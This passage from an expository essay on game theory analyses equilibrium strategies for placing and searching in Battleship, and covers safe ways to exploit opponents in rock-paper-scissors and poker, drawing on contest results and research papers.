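The probability map, explained below, never took more than 73 shots to finish a game. A random shooter finishes within 73 shots in fewer than one game in 300, and would beat the map far less often, because the map usually finishes much sooner. The map's median is 42 shots, and a random shooter has about a one in 26 million chance of finishing within that many.

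A random shooter needs about 95 shots on average wherever the ships are. The opponent therefore gains nothing by knowing that the shots are random, but 95 shots is a terrible average.

### A ship on a row of four cells

The full game is too large to solve by hand, but a tiny version shows how the equilibrium can differ from equal chances. The placer hides a two-cell ship on a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, so the ship can lie on cells 1–2, 2–3 or 3–4. The game ends at the first hit. The searcher tries to minimize the number of shots and the placer tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

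If the placer chooses each position with probability 1/3, a searcher who opens at cell 2 hits with probability 2/3, because two of the three positions cover that cell. After a miss, the ship must be on cells 3–4, so a shot at cell 3 hits. The average number of shots to the first hit is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3.

The placer does better by never using the middle position and choosing each end half the time. No cell belongs to both end positions, so the opening shot hits at most half the time, and the searcher needs an average of at least 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2 shots.

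Always opening on cell 2 is a best response to uniform placement, but a placer who notices the habit can put the ship on cells 3–4 every time, and the searcher then always needs two shots. To avoid this, the searcher can toss a coin to decide whether to fire at cell 2 and then cell 3, or the other way round:

| | Ship on 1–2 | Ship on 2–3 | Ship on 3–4 | Average against uniform placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
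| **cell 2, then 3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| **cell 3, then 2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| **coin toss between them** | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| **all cells in random order** | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

With the coin toss, the searcher never needs more than 3/2 shots on average. The placer can make every searcher average at least 3/2, so the value of the game is 3/2 shots. If the placer chooses uniformly among the possible placements, the searcher can average 1/6 of a shot less than this. Firing in random order takes the searcher 1/6 of a shot more on average, and always opening on cell 2 can take half a shot more.

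The coin-tossing searcher also does as well against uniform placement as a best response would. Equilibrium play gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes in rock-paper-scissors, but in this game it saves half a shot whenever the ship is in the middle, even if the searcher doesn't know the placer has made a mistake. Against a placer who always uses cells 3–4, however, the coin toss still takes 3/2 shots, while a searcher who had noticed the pattern would need only one.

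### Two small boards

In the course notes *A version of Battleship*, Anstee solves a game on a board of two rows and three columns. One player hides a two-square ship, which has seven possible positions, and the other fires a single shot. The placer wins a point if the shot misses and loses a point if it hits.

With uniform placement, the ship covers each of the two squares in the middle column in three of its seven possible positions, and each of the other squares in only two. A searcher who fires at a middle square hits with probability 3/7, so the placer averages 1/7 of a point. At equilibrium, the placer averages 1/3 of a point. One way to achieve this is to choose among the three vertical positions with equal probability. These positions cover the board without overlapping, so each square contains part of the ship with probability 1/3, and the searcher can't improve the odds by choosing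 one square over another.

In equilibrium, the searcher can fire at each of the six squares with equal probability. This is safe because the searcher has only one shot, so there are no earlier results to use.

On a three-by-three board, a two-square ship has twelve possible positions. Four of them include the centre square, three include any given square in the middle of a side, and two include any given corner. If the ship is placed uniformly at random, a single shot at the centre hits a third of the time, more often than a shot at any other square.

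A placer who chooses uniformly among the eight positions that include a corner reduces the chance of a hit to at most 1/4, and a shot at the centre always misses. A searcher who picks one of the four side squares at random can guarantee the same 1/4, because every position of the ship contains exactly one of them. An equilibrium searcher therefore never fires at the centre, even though it is the best target when the placer chooses uniformly among all possible positions.

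Equal probabilities still have a role, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. If an equilibrium placement strategy favours one corner, its rotated and reflected versions are also equilibrium strategies, and so is an even mixture of them all. There is therefore always an equilibrium that gives the same probability to any two positions that a rotation or reflection turns into each other. Other positions, such as one that covers a corner and one that doesn't, may need different probabilities. On a two-by-two board, rotation can turn any of the four positions of a two-square ship into any other, so choosing among them with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy.

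### Probability maps

On the full board, a searcher who knows nothing about an opponent can begin by assuming that every legal layout is equally likely. Some squares are then better targets because ships can cover them in more ways. A carrier can lie in 120 positions on an empty board. Ten of these cover each of the four central squares, but only two cover each corner. The difference is smaller for the destroyer, which can cover a central square in four positions and a corner in two.

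A probability map is a table that scores every square according to how likely it is to contain a ship. To build one in the way DataGenetics describes, a program does the following before each shot:

1. For each ship still afloat, it lists every position that fits the misses and the ships already sunk.
2. It adds one point to every square in each of those positions.
3. If it has hit a ship without sinking it, it gives much more weight to positions that pass through the hit.
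4. It fires at the square with the highest score.

Each square scores one point for every way a ship can be placed across it. On an empty board, each central square scores 34 points and each corner 10. Every miss lowers the scores of the squares around it, because fewer placements can cover them.

Adding up ships separately is only an approximation, since it ignores the rule against overlaps. Ballpark Figures' *Battleship*, a post by the creator of a mathematics video channel, counts complete fleets instead. A contributor to HaskellWiki's *Talk:Battleship game combinatorics* counted 30,093,975,536 layouts on the standard board. Swapping the two three-square ships makes no difference to the search, so about 15 billion layouts remain to check before the first shot. The post's program saves time by reusing its earlier decisions when a position recurs, but 10,000 simulated games still took about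 a day.

This searcher needed 44.7 shots on average against random fleets. When it ignored announcements that a ship had sunk, the average rose to 46.9, mostly because it kept firing past the ends of ships it had already sunk.

The map depends on the assumption that the opponent places ships uniformly at random, which is probably false because few people do. Ballpark Figures defends the assumption on two grounds. First, treating all squares as equally likely to hold a ship also assumes something about the opponent, namely that they make a special effort to use the edges and corners. Second, uniform placement becomes a more plausible assumption as the game goes on, because an opponent may well prefer corners but will hardly have planned which way a cruiser should lie given one hit and three misses in particular places.

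A searcher who knows something about the opponent can include it in the map by weighting each layout by how likely this opponent is to use it. Against an opponent who puts a ship on the edge in nine games out of ten, the best opening shot may be far from the centre.

### Looking further than the next shot

A greedy searcher always fires at the cell most likely to contain a ship, ignoring how that shot will affect later ones. Suppose a two-cell ship lies on a row of seven cells, with all six positions equally likely. Each of the cells from 2 to 6 has a 1/3 chance of being part of the ship, so a greedy searcher could open on any of them. Opening on cell 2 and continuing with 4 and 6 finds the ship in 2 shots on average. Opening on cell 3 means that the position on cells 1–2 needs a separate shot, which raises the average to 13/6 shots even with the best continuation.

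Audinot, Bonnet and Viennot (2014), in *Optimal Strategies against a Random Opponent in Battleship*, looked for the search that sinks a randomly placed fleet in the fewest shots on average. On small grids they calculated it exactly and found that greedy searching is not always optimal. The standard grid was too large for this, so they calculated upper and lower bounds on the best possible average instead. Even an exact answer would give only the best response to random placement, and an opponent who knew the search could place ships differently.

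A well-known way to plan shots is to treat the board as a checkerboard and fire only at the dark squares. Every ship covers at least two neighbouring squares, one of which must be dark, so the searcher will hit every ship within 50 shots. Once the two-square destroyer has sunk, the searcher can space the shots more widely.

Searching only the dark squares of a checkerboard helps a player who otherwise searches at random, but it slightly worsened the greedy searcher's average in the Ballpark Figures post, from 44.7 to 45.4 shots. Using the restriction for only the first 15 to 50 shots didn't help either. The map already tends to space its shots well, so the restriction mostly prevented good shots. According to the post, though, a careful checkerboard search should never need more than about 65 shots, while the greedy search sometimes does.

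*Efficient Algorithms for Battleship* (Crombez, da Fonseca and Gerard, 2020) studies how to sink a ship with as few misses as possible after the first hit. It considers a single ship of known shape, which need not be a straight line. If the searcher knows that the ship is straight and horizontal, they can sink it with at most one miss. They fire along the row in one direction from the first hit and, if a shot misses, return to the first hit and fire the other way. If the straight ship may also be vertical, the searcher can miss three times.

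All these studies count shots, but a player wins Battleship by finishing first, and the plan with the lowest average number of shots may not be the most likely to win. Suppose the opponent is certain to win in two turns. One plan would finish the game in exactly three shots, and another would take either two or six, with equal probability. The first plan has the lower average, three shots against four, but it always loses. The second wins half the time if the searcher fires first. Ballpark Figures strongly suspects that such situations arise in the real game, but had not found a concrete example and doubts that they matter much.

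### Placing five ships

Both small boards suggest that ships should be placed so that no square is a better target than any other. Ballpark Figures first tried to do this on the full board by looking for placement probabilities that give every square the same chance of containing a particular ship.

A player can place the destroyer or the carrier so that every square is equally likely to contain it. Fifty destroyers would cover the board without overlapping, as would twenty carriers. A player who chooses one of those fifty positions at random gives every square a 1/50 chance of containing the destroyer.

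The other three ships can't be placed so that every square is equally likely to be covered. Colouring the board in two-by-two blocks, alternately dark and light, gives 52 dark squares and 48 light ones. If every square were equally likely to contain part of the four-square battleship, it would cover slightly more dark squares than light ones on average, but it always covers two of each. A colouring with three colours in diagonal stripes gives the same result for the three-square ships.

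Even where this method makes a ship hard to find, it may be a bad idea. If the destroyer is always in one of fifty places that do not overlap, an opponent who knows this can sink it with the next shot after hitting it.

This matters in the four-cell game. Suppose the game continues until the ship sinks. If the placer uses only the two end positions, the searcher finds the ship in 3/2 shots on average and then knows where the other half is, so sinking it takes 5/2 shots on average. With uniform placement, a searcher who hits cell 2 doesn't know whether to try cell 1 or cell 3 next. Any search can sink the ship in two shots for at most one of the three positions and needs at least three shots for the others, so the average is at least 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 8/3.

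The searcher can guarantee an average of 8/3 shots by picking one of the three positions at random and shooting so that a ship there sinks in two shots. Uniform placement is therefore the equilibrium when the game ends with the sinking, although it was a mistake when the game ended at the first hit.

For the full board, Ballpark Figures used a computer search. The program adjusted the placement probabilities of one ship at a time and kept any change that made that ship take longer to find and sink. The opponent searched greedily using these probabilities, so it could adapt to any bias. Each ship on its own took one or two more shots to sink, but with all five combined into a fleet, the opponent needed fewer shots than against random placement.

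The reason was that each shot searches for all the hidden ships at once, so the delays from hiding each ship better overlap, while the times taken to sink the ships add together, and the new placements had made the ships a little easier to sink. The author then gave less weight to the time each ship took to find, with the largest reductions for ships that were rarely found last. The destroyer was found last in 49 percent of games and the carrier in only 4.5 percent. After that change, and once the searcher made proper use of announcements that a ship had sunk, the new placements gained about half a shot over random ones.

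A great deal of work gained only half a shot out of 45, and the author concludes that random placement is probably fairly close to optimal. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the program chose each ship's position separately and so could not learn, for example, to put ships next to each other. The author suspects that doing so is a good idea because greedy searchers avoid the squares beside a sunken ship. *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games* (2018) also used a computer to look for a good probability distribution over fleets, but only one of the optimisation methods it tried found anything meaningful.

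The standard game seems to be unsolved. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) calculated exact exploitability in Battleship only for a two-by-two board with one ship. They describe the calculation as intractable for their seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten boards. On those boards, they tested whether a trained program plays better if it continues training during the game from the current position. The program that kept training won more than 80 percent of games against one that did not. This shows that the original program was far from perfect, but not how close either program is to equilibrium.

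### Fixed opening sequences

Until its first hit, a search program gets only misses in response to its shots. A program that makes no random choices will therefore fire at the same squares in the same order in every game until it hits a ship, however sophisticated its calculations. An opponent who knows this order can place ships to delay the first hit as long as possible. Ballpark Figures acknowledges this weakness in the greedy searcher, which an opponent could beat fairly easily by putting ships in the corners.

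One remedy is to rotate or reflect the sequence at random before each game, which gives up to eight versions. In the four-cell game this produces the equilibrium, since reflecting the row turns an opening on cell 2 into an opening on cell 3. On the three-by-three board it does not help a searcher who opens in the centre, because the centre does not move. On the full board it would hide which central square comes first, but an opponent could still rely on the edges coming late.

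A commenter on the Ballpark Figures post makes this objection and suggests a different kind of opening. The searcher picks a number from 0 to 5 at random, then fires in random order at every square whose row and column numbers add up to a total that leaves that remainder when divided by six. These squares form a set of diagonals containing 16 to 18 squares. A ship of *k* squares crosses the chosen diagonals with probability *k*/6 wherever it is placed, so no location is safer than another during this part of the search. The searcher will hit the carrier with probability 5/6 and the destroyer with probability 1/3. This doesn't prove that the opening belongs to an equilibrium, but a searcher who uses it doesn't predictably neglect the edges, as one who follows the map does.

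A contest that tests searchers only against random fleets does not penalise a fixed sequence of shots. In one such contest, eight groups of students in a university mathematics class designed search patterns. *Battleship Commander Competition Results* reports that the winner was the Swirl Search, which starts in the centre and spirals outward, firing at every other square. It needed 53.1 shots on average and made no random choices. An opponent choosing the layout could have placed a destroyer at the end of the spiral, where it would have stayed hidden for up to 50 searching shots.

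The organisers' comparison program, "Random Guess", averaged 59.6 shots, and two of the eight student entries did slightly worse. Random firing took far longer in the DataGenetics simulations, at 97 shots. The difference arises because the "pure random" search, as *Example Competition Strategies* describes it, follows up each hit until the ship sinks and chooses at random only while looking for the next ship. Following up hits therefore accounts for most of the improvement over random firing, and the best search pattern saved only about another six shots.

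### The Entelect Challenge

Entrants in the 2017 Entelect Challenge, a programming contest, wrote programs to play Battleship, both placing ships and firing. Entelect (2017), the South African software company that ran the contest, announced several competitions over the year and said the game engine would keep changing. Afterwards, some of the leading entrants described their programs in *Curious*, a thread on the organisers' forum.

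One entrant later said they had concentrated "far too much" on searching as well as possible against a random layout. The program simulated up to 15 million fleets in the two seconds allowed for each turn and used them to build a probability map. The entrant had noticed that greedy shooting led to poor opening patterns, so from the second round of the contest the program followed a fixed opening sequence until it hit a ship or the sequence ended. The entrant chose the sequence as a whole, based on how rarely all of its shots would miss. The final sequence missed every ship on only 4.08 percent of random boards.

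The program came 12th. Its opponents did not place their ships at random, and many put ships near the edges because they expected searchers to begin in the middle. The 4.08 percent figure therefore does not measure how often the opening missed against them. The entrant had given little thought to how others would place their ships and blamed this for not catching the leaders.

MajorPAIN, who finished third in the last qualifying round and fourth in the final, saw in the second battle that most players preferred to place their ships at the edges, and so began by firing there. Another entrant, who reached the top six in every event, treated about 68 squares in the middle of the board as though they were already hit. This entrant used special weapons to cover that area, fired ordinary shots at the squares outside it, and placed all their own ships in the two outer rows.

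In level-k reasoning, a player who hides ships at the edges is responding to opponents who search the middle, and a player one level higher responds by searching the edges. One finalist warned that an entrant could build a "perfect bot" and still lose to programs designed to beat perfect bots.

The next response in the cycle was MajorPAIN's clustered layout, which hid the submarine among the other ships on the theory that searchers would leave the area after sinking its neighbours. The entrant who avoided the middle lost both matches against this layout without ever finding the submarine, and expected to lose all hundred if they played that many. Two matches are weak evidence, but the explanation fits what greedy searchers do around sunken ships, and it supports the suspicion in the Ballpark Figures post that placing ships together helps.

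MajorPAIN's own preference for the edges had a limit. The program kept a score for each of the two outermost rings of squares, starting at 100 and 75. A miss in a ring subtracted 2 points from its score, and a hit added 2. The program fired at the ring with the higher score until both scores fell below 50, then switched to an ordinary probability map. Against an opponent with no ships in either ring, it would miss 39 times before switching. A wrong prediction could therefore waste many shots, though it would do less harm than ignoring most of the board.

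But MotoGrimler, one of the strongest entrants, came first in one event and second in two others without aiming at the edges. MotoGrimler's map treated every possible position of the remaining ships alike, which is much the same assumption as the program in 12th place started from. The ship placement did take opponents into account. Two ships went along the sides, two larger ones a little further in, and one at a random place in the middle, so that a search starting in either area would take a while to find the rest. Good placement may have mattered more than predicting where opponents would put their ships.

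The contest also differed from ordinary Battleship in ways that affected placement and search. Entrants in *Game Engine Phase 2* (2017), another forum thread, discuss a double shot and a seeker missile, which used energy. The missile searched the area around its target for a ship, and a complete miss ruled out 15 squares. Ships carried the weapons, so it made sense to protect the submarine, which carried the missile, even if that put other ships at greater risk. Players also had a shield that blocked shots for a few rounds. Some finalists thought it was best used to protect the last square of the last ship, and one estimated that this added almost ten rounds.

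Each pair of programs also played too few games for the rankings to be reliable. MotoGrimler fell to eighth in the final and compared a match to tossing a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. If each of eight finalists plays the others once, a program with a 55 percent chance of winning each match would win 3.85 of its seven matches on average, against 3.5 for an average program, with a standard deviation of 1.3 wins. An advantage of that size would take about 400 matches to reach two standard deviations.

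The entrants explained their own results and had few ways to check their explanations. MajorPAIN played more than 10,000 practice matches in a night, but its only available opponents were other versions of the same program, built on the same author's ideas about where ships would be.

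## Exploiting opponents while limiting one's own exposure

A Battleship player who expects ships at the edges wastes shots if the opponent put them elsewhere. Rock-paper-scissors players take a similar risk whenever they act on a prediction, because only uniform play has an exploitability of 0. Any attempt to profit from one opponent's habit gives some other opponent a way to win points. But players can choose how much to risk, and some ways of exploiting a habit are much safer than others.

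### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose Alice believes that Bob throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. As in the earlier example, paper then earns 1/4 of a point per round, rock 0 and scissors −1/4. Four of her options are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round if she is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **uniform play** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
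| **paper a third of the time, otherwise uniform** | 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| **no scissors** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **constant paper** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The second and third strategies are equally exploitable, but the third earns twice as much. Its extra paper throws all replace scissors, the worst throw against Bob. It still throws rock a third of the time, which protects Alice if Bob starts throwing scissors to beat her paper.

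No strategy with an exploitability of 1/3 earns more than 1/6 against these frequencies. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be Alice's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, so that her gain is (*b* − *c*)/4, and let *e* be her exploitability. An opponent who always throws scissors earns *b* − *a* against her, and one who always throws paper earns *a* − *c*. Neither amount can be more than *e*, and they add up to *b* − *c*, so *b* − *c* is at most 2*e*. Her gain is therefore at most *e*/2, which is 1/6 when *e* is 1/3.

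Alice can reach this limit by throwing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + *e* and scissors with 1/3 − *e*. At *e* = 1/3 she no longer throws scissors, so for larger *e* she can only throw more paper by throwing less rock, and her best possible gain is (1 + *e*)/8.

On a graph of gain against exploitability, her best options form two straight lines. The first rises from uniform play to the strategy with no scissors, and the second, a quarter as steep, continues from there to constant paper. The strategy with no scissors therefore achieves two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the possible exploitability.

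If Alice is right about Bob, the strategy without scissors gains her 167 points on average over a thousand rounds, and always playing paper gains her 250. At worst, she loses 333 points with the first strategy and 1,000 with the second. If Bob actually favours scissors, playing it half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, she loses 83 points with the first strategy and 250 with the second.

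In a game with only two options, a player can be partly cautious only by mixing the best response with the equilibrium. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses these mixtures in matching pennies, where gain and exploitability rise in proportion. The table shows that with three options, a simple mixture can give up half the gain.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to calculate good compromises in much larger games. They start from a model, or estimate, of the opponent's strategy. They assume the opponent follows the model with probability *q* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. A restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this altered game. They give the example of meeting a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75 percent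 of hands as the old one did.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, Alice's average payoff is *q* times her gain against the model, minus (1 − *q*) times her exploitability. The best strategy depends on *q*:

- If *q* is below 2/3, Alice should play uniformly. Bob can use his free rounds to throw more paper and scissors, which brings his overall frequencies back to equal thirds and leaves her nothing to exploit.
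- If *q* is between 2/3 and 8/9, Bob throws rock more than a third of the time whatever he does with his free rounds. Alice should throw rock a third of the time and paper two thirds.
- If *q* is above 8/9, Bob has too few free rounds to punish constant paper, so she should play it.

Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response always earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. A strategy that earned more against the model without being more exploitable would lose no more than the restricted response when the opponent plays freely, so it would do better overall. That is impossible because the restricted response is already the best reply to this opponent.

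Choosing *q* is harder. Ganzfried and Sun mention 0.95 and 0.99 as typical values, which gave good results in poker. In Alice's example, both are above 8/9 and would give her no protection. It is safer to decide on an acceptable exploitability and then look for the *q* that produces it.

Johanson and colleagues did this in limit Texas hold'em. They modelled each of seven poker programs by counting its actions, typically over five million hands. For each program they then calculated an ordinary best response and a restricted one with an exploitability of about 100, both in a simplified version of the game. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand. They tested the results in the full game against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one:

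| Target program | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PsOpti4** | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| **PsOpti6** | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| **A60** | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| **A80** | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| **S1239** | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| **S1399** | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| **S2298** | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

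The ordinary best responses did badly against programs they were not designed for. The one designed for A60 lost at least 305 to each of the other programs. No restricted response lost more than 45 to any opponent, and several kept most of the gain against their target. The responses to A60 and A80 did not, because those two programs were so weak that a limit of 100 ruled out most of the possible winnings.

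However, the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same opponents, and so did the seven restricted responses taken together. A restricted response is therefore useful mainly if the player can tell when to use it.

To test this, Johanson and colleagues built a program that chose among four restricted responses according to its results during a 1,000-hand match. Against two competition programs that had not been used to design it, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A version that chose among four ordinary best responses did poorly against the same two opponents.

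Ganzfried and Sun think it is too pessimistic to assume that the opponent will do the worst possible thing whenever the model fails. They suggest that if Alice is fairly confident in her model, she should prepare for opponents who differ from it only slightly. For example, if each of Bob's frequencies is within 0.02 of her estimate, always playing paper still earns her at least 0.21 points per round. This is a good argument for exploiting an opponent with a fixed strategy she has observed for a long time, but it doesn't help against one who notices that she always plays paper and changes strategy.

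### Learning from few observations

Alice might play uniformly until she has some evidence about Bob. By the earlier estimate, 65 rounds or so would let her detect a player who throws rock half the time, with a success rate of about four matches in five. Waiting that long would lose her about 16 of the 250 points that constant paper could earn over the match. A small bias could take longer than the whole match to detect, so a player who insisted on such a test would rarely exploit a small bias.

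If Bob plays uniformly, every strategy scores 0 on average against him, so Alice loses nothing on average by wrongly concluding that he is biased, the error a conventional statistical test guards against. She loses points on average only if Bob has some other bias or responds to what she does. Her results after she changes strategy are better evidence of either than the throws he made before.

Bayesian methods let her use weak evidence without waiting for a fixed threshold. The standard version for games like this one uses the Dirichlet distribution. She starts with an imaginary count for each throw and adds the throws she observes. Suppose she starts with ten of each, and in the first 30 rounds Bob throws 15 rocks, 8 papers and 7 scissors. She then estimates his probabilities as 25/60, 18/60 and 17/60. Paper has an expected gain of 0.13 points per round, half the gain calculated from the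 raw frequencies.

These estimates are averages over the many strategies Bob might be using. Ganzfried and Sun prove that Alice can respond to the average alone, because her expected payoff against it equals her expected payoff against the whole range of possibilities. This makes the calculation much easier, but it also means uncertainty about Bob does not make her best response more cautious. After Bob throws rock once, her estimates are 11/31 for rock and 10/31 each for paper and scissors, and her best response is already to throw paper every time. To be careful, she has to limit her exploitability separately.

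Hidden information makes learning slower. In one of Ganzfried and Sun's examples, each player puts $1 in the pot. The first player holds a king or a jack with equal probability and bets either $10 or $1. The second player always holds a queen and must call or fold. Calling a $10 bet is better than folding if the first player has the jack more than 5/11 of the times they bet $10. But if the second player folds, the card stays hidden, so the second player can't tell whether the bet was a bluff. Ganzfried and Sun developed the first exact Bayesian method for games of this type when the second player never sees the card.

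An opponent may also feign a weakness. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts very cautiously and becomes aggressive once the other player begins to exploit the caution. The switch can also be unplanned, as when a player who has been dealt bad cards notices that they look cautious and starts bluffing.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who waits and watches lets the opponent set this trap without losing points on average. If Bob throws rock half the time for 65 rounds while Alice plays uniformly at random, his expected score is 0. Suppose she then switches to constant paper, he switches to constant scissors, and she takes 20 rounds to notice. She loses 20 points, whereas she would lose about 7 with the strategy that uses no scissors.

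### A budget for losses

Alice can also limit her total losses over a match. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, designed a method for this called Safe Policy Selection, and tested it on programs from the first rock-paper-scissors competition. It takes a program that predicts its opponents and controls how closely the player follows its advice:

1. The player has an allowance, which starts at 1 point.
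2. In each round, the existing program recommends a throw. The player gives that throw the highest probability it can without letting its exploitability exceed the allowance.
3. After the round, the player adds to the allowance the average payoff of its mixed strategy against the throw that the opponent actually made. If this average is negative, the allowance shrinks.
4. The player also adds a small fixed amount, which is 1/2 before the second round, 1/3 before the third, and so on.

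If the program recommends paper, this produces the same strategies as Alice's two lines. For example, with an allowance of 0.2, the player throws rock with probability 0.33, paper with probability 0.53 and scissors with probability 0.13.

Against an opponent who always makes the most damaging throw, the player loses its whole allowance in every round and has only the fixed addition to risk in the next. Its expected losses are then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 7.5 points over a thousand rounds. If the recommendations are good, the allowance grows and the player soon follows them completely.

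McCracken and Bowling ran round robins with 24 of the competition programs and a uniform player, and added the method to one program at a time. They also tried Hedge, the learning rule mentioned earlier, which here chose between uniform play and the program's recommendation. The table gives total scores over 24 matches for some of the programs:

| | Original program | With the allowance | With Hedge |
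|---|---|---|---|
| **Iocaine Powder** | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| **MegaHAL** | 2,751 | 2,838 | 2,632 |
| **RussRocker4** | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| **Peterbot** | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The allowance significantly improved 15 of the 24 programs and significantly harmed none. RussRocker4 rose from 11th place to 4th because it stopped losing heavily to the strongest programs. Its average result against Iocaine Powder improved from −519 to −14. The player that chose uniformly at random came 20th of 25.

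The allowance made little difference to Iocaine Powder, which could already fall back on a random guess. With the allowance, Peterbot, a weak predictor, stopped losing but did not become a winner. Its score of 101 points averaged only about four per match.

Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five programs, most of them strong ones. One reason may be that it could only mix the recommended throw with uniform play. In Alice's example, that kind of mixture earned half as much as the best strategy with the same exploitability.

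*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) objects that the method is proved safe only for an infinitely long match. In a finite match, the player can expect to lose a little to a perfect opponent. But over a thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a loss of 7.5 points is small compared with the effect of luck.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

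Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard. The player's expected payoff per round, averaged over the match, must be at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In earlier work they had conjectured that no player could meet this standard and still exploit opponents. Jeary and Turrini explain that Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved this conjecture for games in which the opponent can give gifts.

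An opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player can then win more than the value of the game without risk, and can risk the difference later.

In the four-cell Battleship game that ends at the first hit, a placer who uses the middle position is hit half a shot sooner, on average, than one who uses an end position if the searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to open on cell 2 or cell 3.

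Suppose the searcher also suspects that this placer favors cells 3–4. In the next game the searcher can open on cell 3 without tossing a coin. If the ship is on cells 3–4, this saves half a shot. If the ship is on cells 1–2, the search takes two shots, half a shot more than the value of the game. The gift offsets that extra half shot, so over the two games the searcher does no worse than the equilibrium guarantees.

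A hit on cell 2 could come from a ship in the middle or one on cells 1–2, so the searcher can't count it as a gift unless the placer reveals the position afterwards. In the version Jeary and Turrini describe, the player likewise assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in any situation that did not arise.

Points won by luck don't count as gifts either. Suppose Alice plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random in the first. If she wins, she risks that point by throwing paper in the second; otherwise she plays uniformly again. An opponent who knows her plan throws scissors after losing the first round and wins the point back. Alice therefore finishes with zero points if she wins the first round, and averages zero if she ties it and −1 if she loses it. Her expected total is −1/3.

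Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because uniform play is the only equilibrium strategy and every opponent's strategy is a best response to it. A player who starts with nothing to risk and waits for a gift will play uniformly all match, even against an opponent who always throws rock. The version in which rock wins 2 points has no gifts either, since its equilibrium also leaves the opponent indifferent between all three throws. McCracken and Bowling's player can exploit opponents in rock-paper-scissors because it is allowed to risk a few points of its own.

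Some mistakes in poker are gifts, such as folding a hand that cannot lose, but many are not. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated the results of equilibrium play in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. Their equilibrium strategy won 0.14 chips per hand from a player who never bets or calls. It won nothing from an overly aggressive player they call the "maniac", although a best response would have won 0.25.

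An opponent who feigns a weakness by giving gifts takes a loss before the trap can work, and a player who risks only those gifts cannot lose more than the opponent has already given away. But an opponent can still feign a habit that gives nothing away, like Bob's extra rock, without losing anything.

### Programs trained to adapt

In 2026, two teams trained neural networks to recognise and exploit poker opponents during a match. Caen and colleagues described one of these networks, StratFormer, in April. They trained it in two phases on Leduc hold'em, the simplified poker game with six cards. In the first phase, it learned to predict its opponents' actions while it played the equilibrium strategy. In the second, it learned to imitate the best response to each opponent. Against opponents with low exploitability, the training also rewarded it for staying close to the equilibrium.

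Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer against 12 opponents not used in its training, with three trials of 3,000 hands each. StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds more per hand than an equilibrium program that played the same deals. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse.

About two thirds of the total gain came from the most exploitable opponent, which raised far too often. Against the other 11, the average gain was about 0.04, less than StratFormer gave up against the equilibrium player. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium program against four of the 12, and lost an extra 0.171 per hand to a player who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect it bluffed too much against this player, who rarely folds.

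These opponents were a hard test because they gave almost no gifts, so StratFormer could gain only by taking risks. Caen and colleagues created them by changing the equilibrium's probabilities only in situations where it mixes several actions. The opponents therefore still chose among actions that are optimal against an equilibrium player, and the equilibrium program's winnings against the 12 averaged almost exactly 0.

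Murgoci and colleagues, who published their work in May, gave their program AlphaExploitem a record of all the earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. They then tested it on those players and on new ones, with and without the record. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column is the average of their best-response figures for the individual opponents:

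| | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem with the record | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kuhn, players from training** | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| **Kuhn, new players** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Leduc, players from training** | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| **Leduc, new players** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play in every case when it had the record. Without the record, it did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents, so it must have been using the record to learn about them during the match. However, the new Leduc opponents were variations and combinations of styles it had met in training, and nearly all the test opponents kept to one strategy throughout.

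AlphaExploitem's losses to an equilibrium player in Leduc shrank during training but did not disappear. Such small losses are weaker evidence of safety than both teams take them to be. A strategy can break even against an equilibrium player and still be highly exploitable, as constant rock shows. To measure these programs' risk, the researchers would have to test them against opponents trained to exploit them, including ones that feign a weakness and then change strategy.

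### Full-size poker

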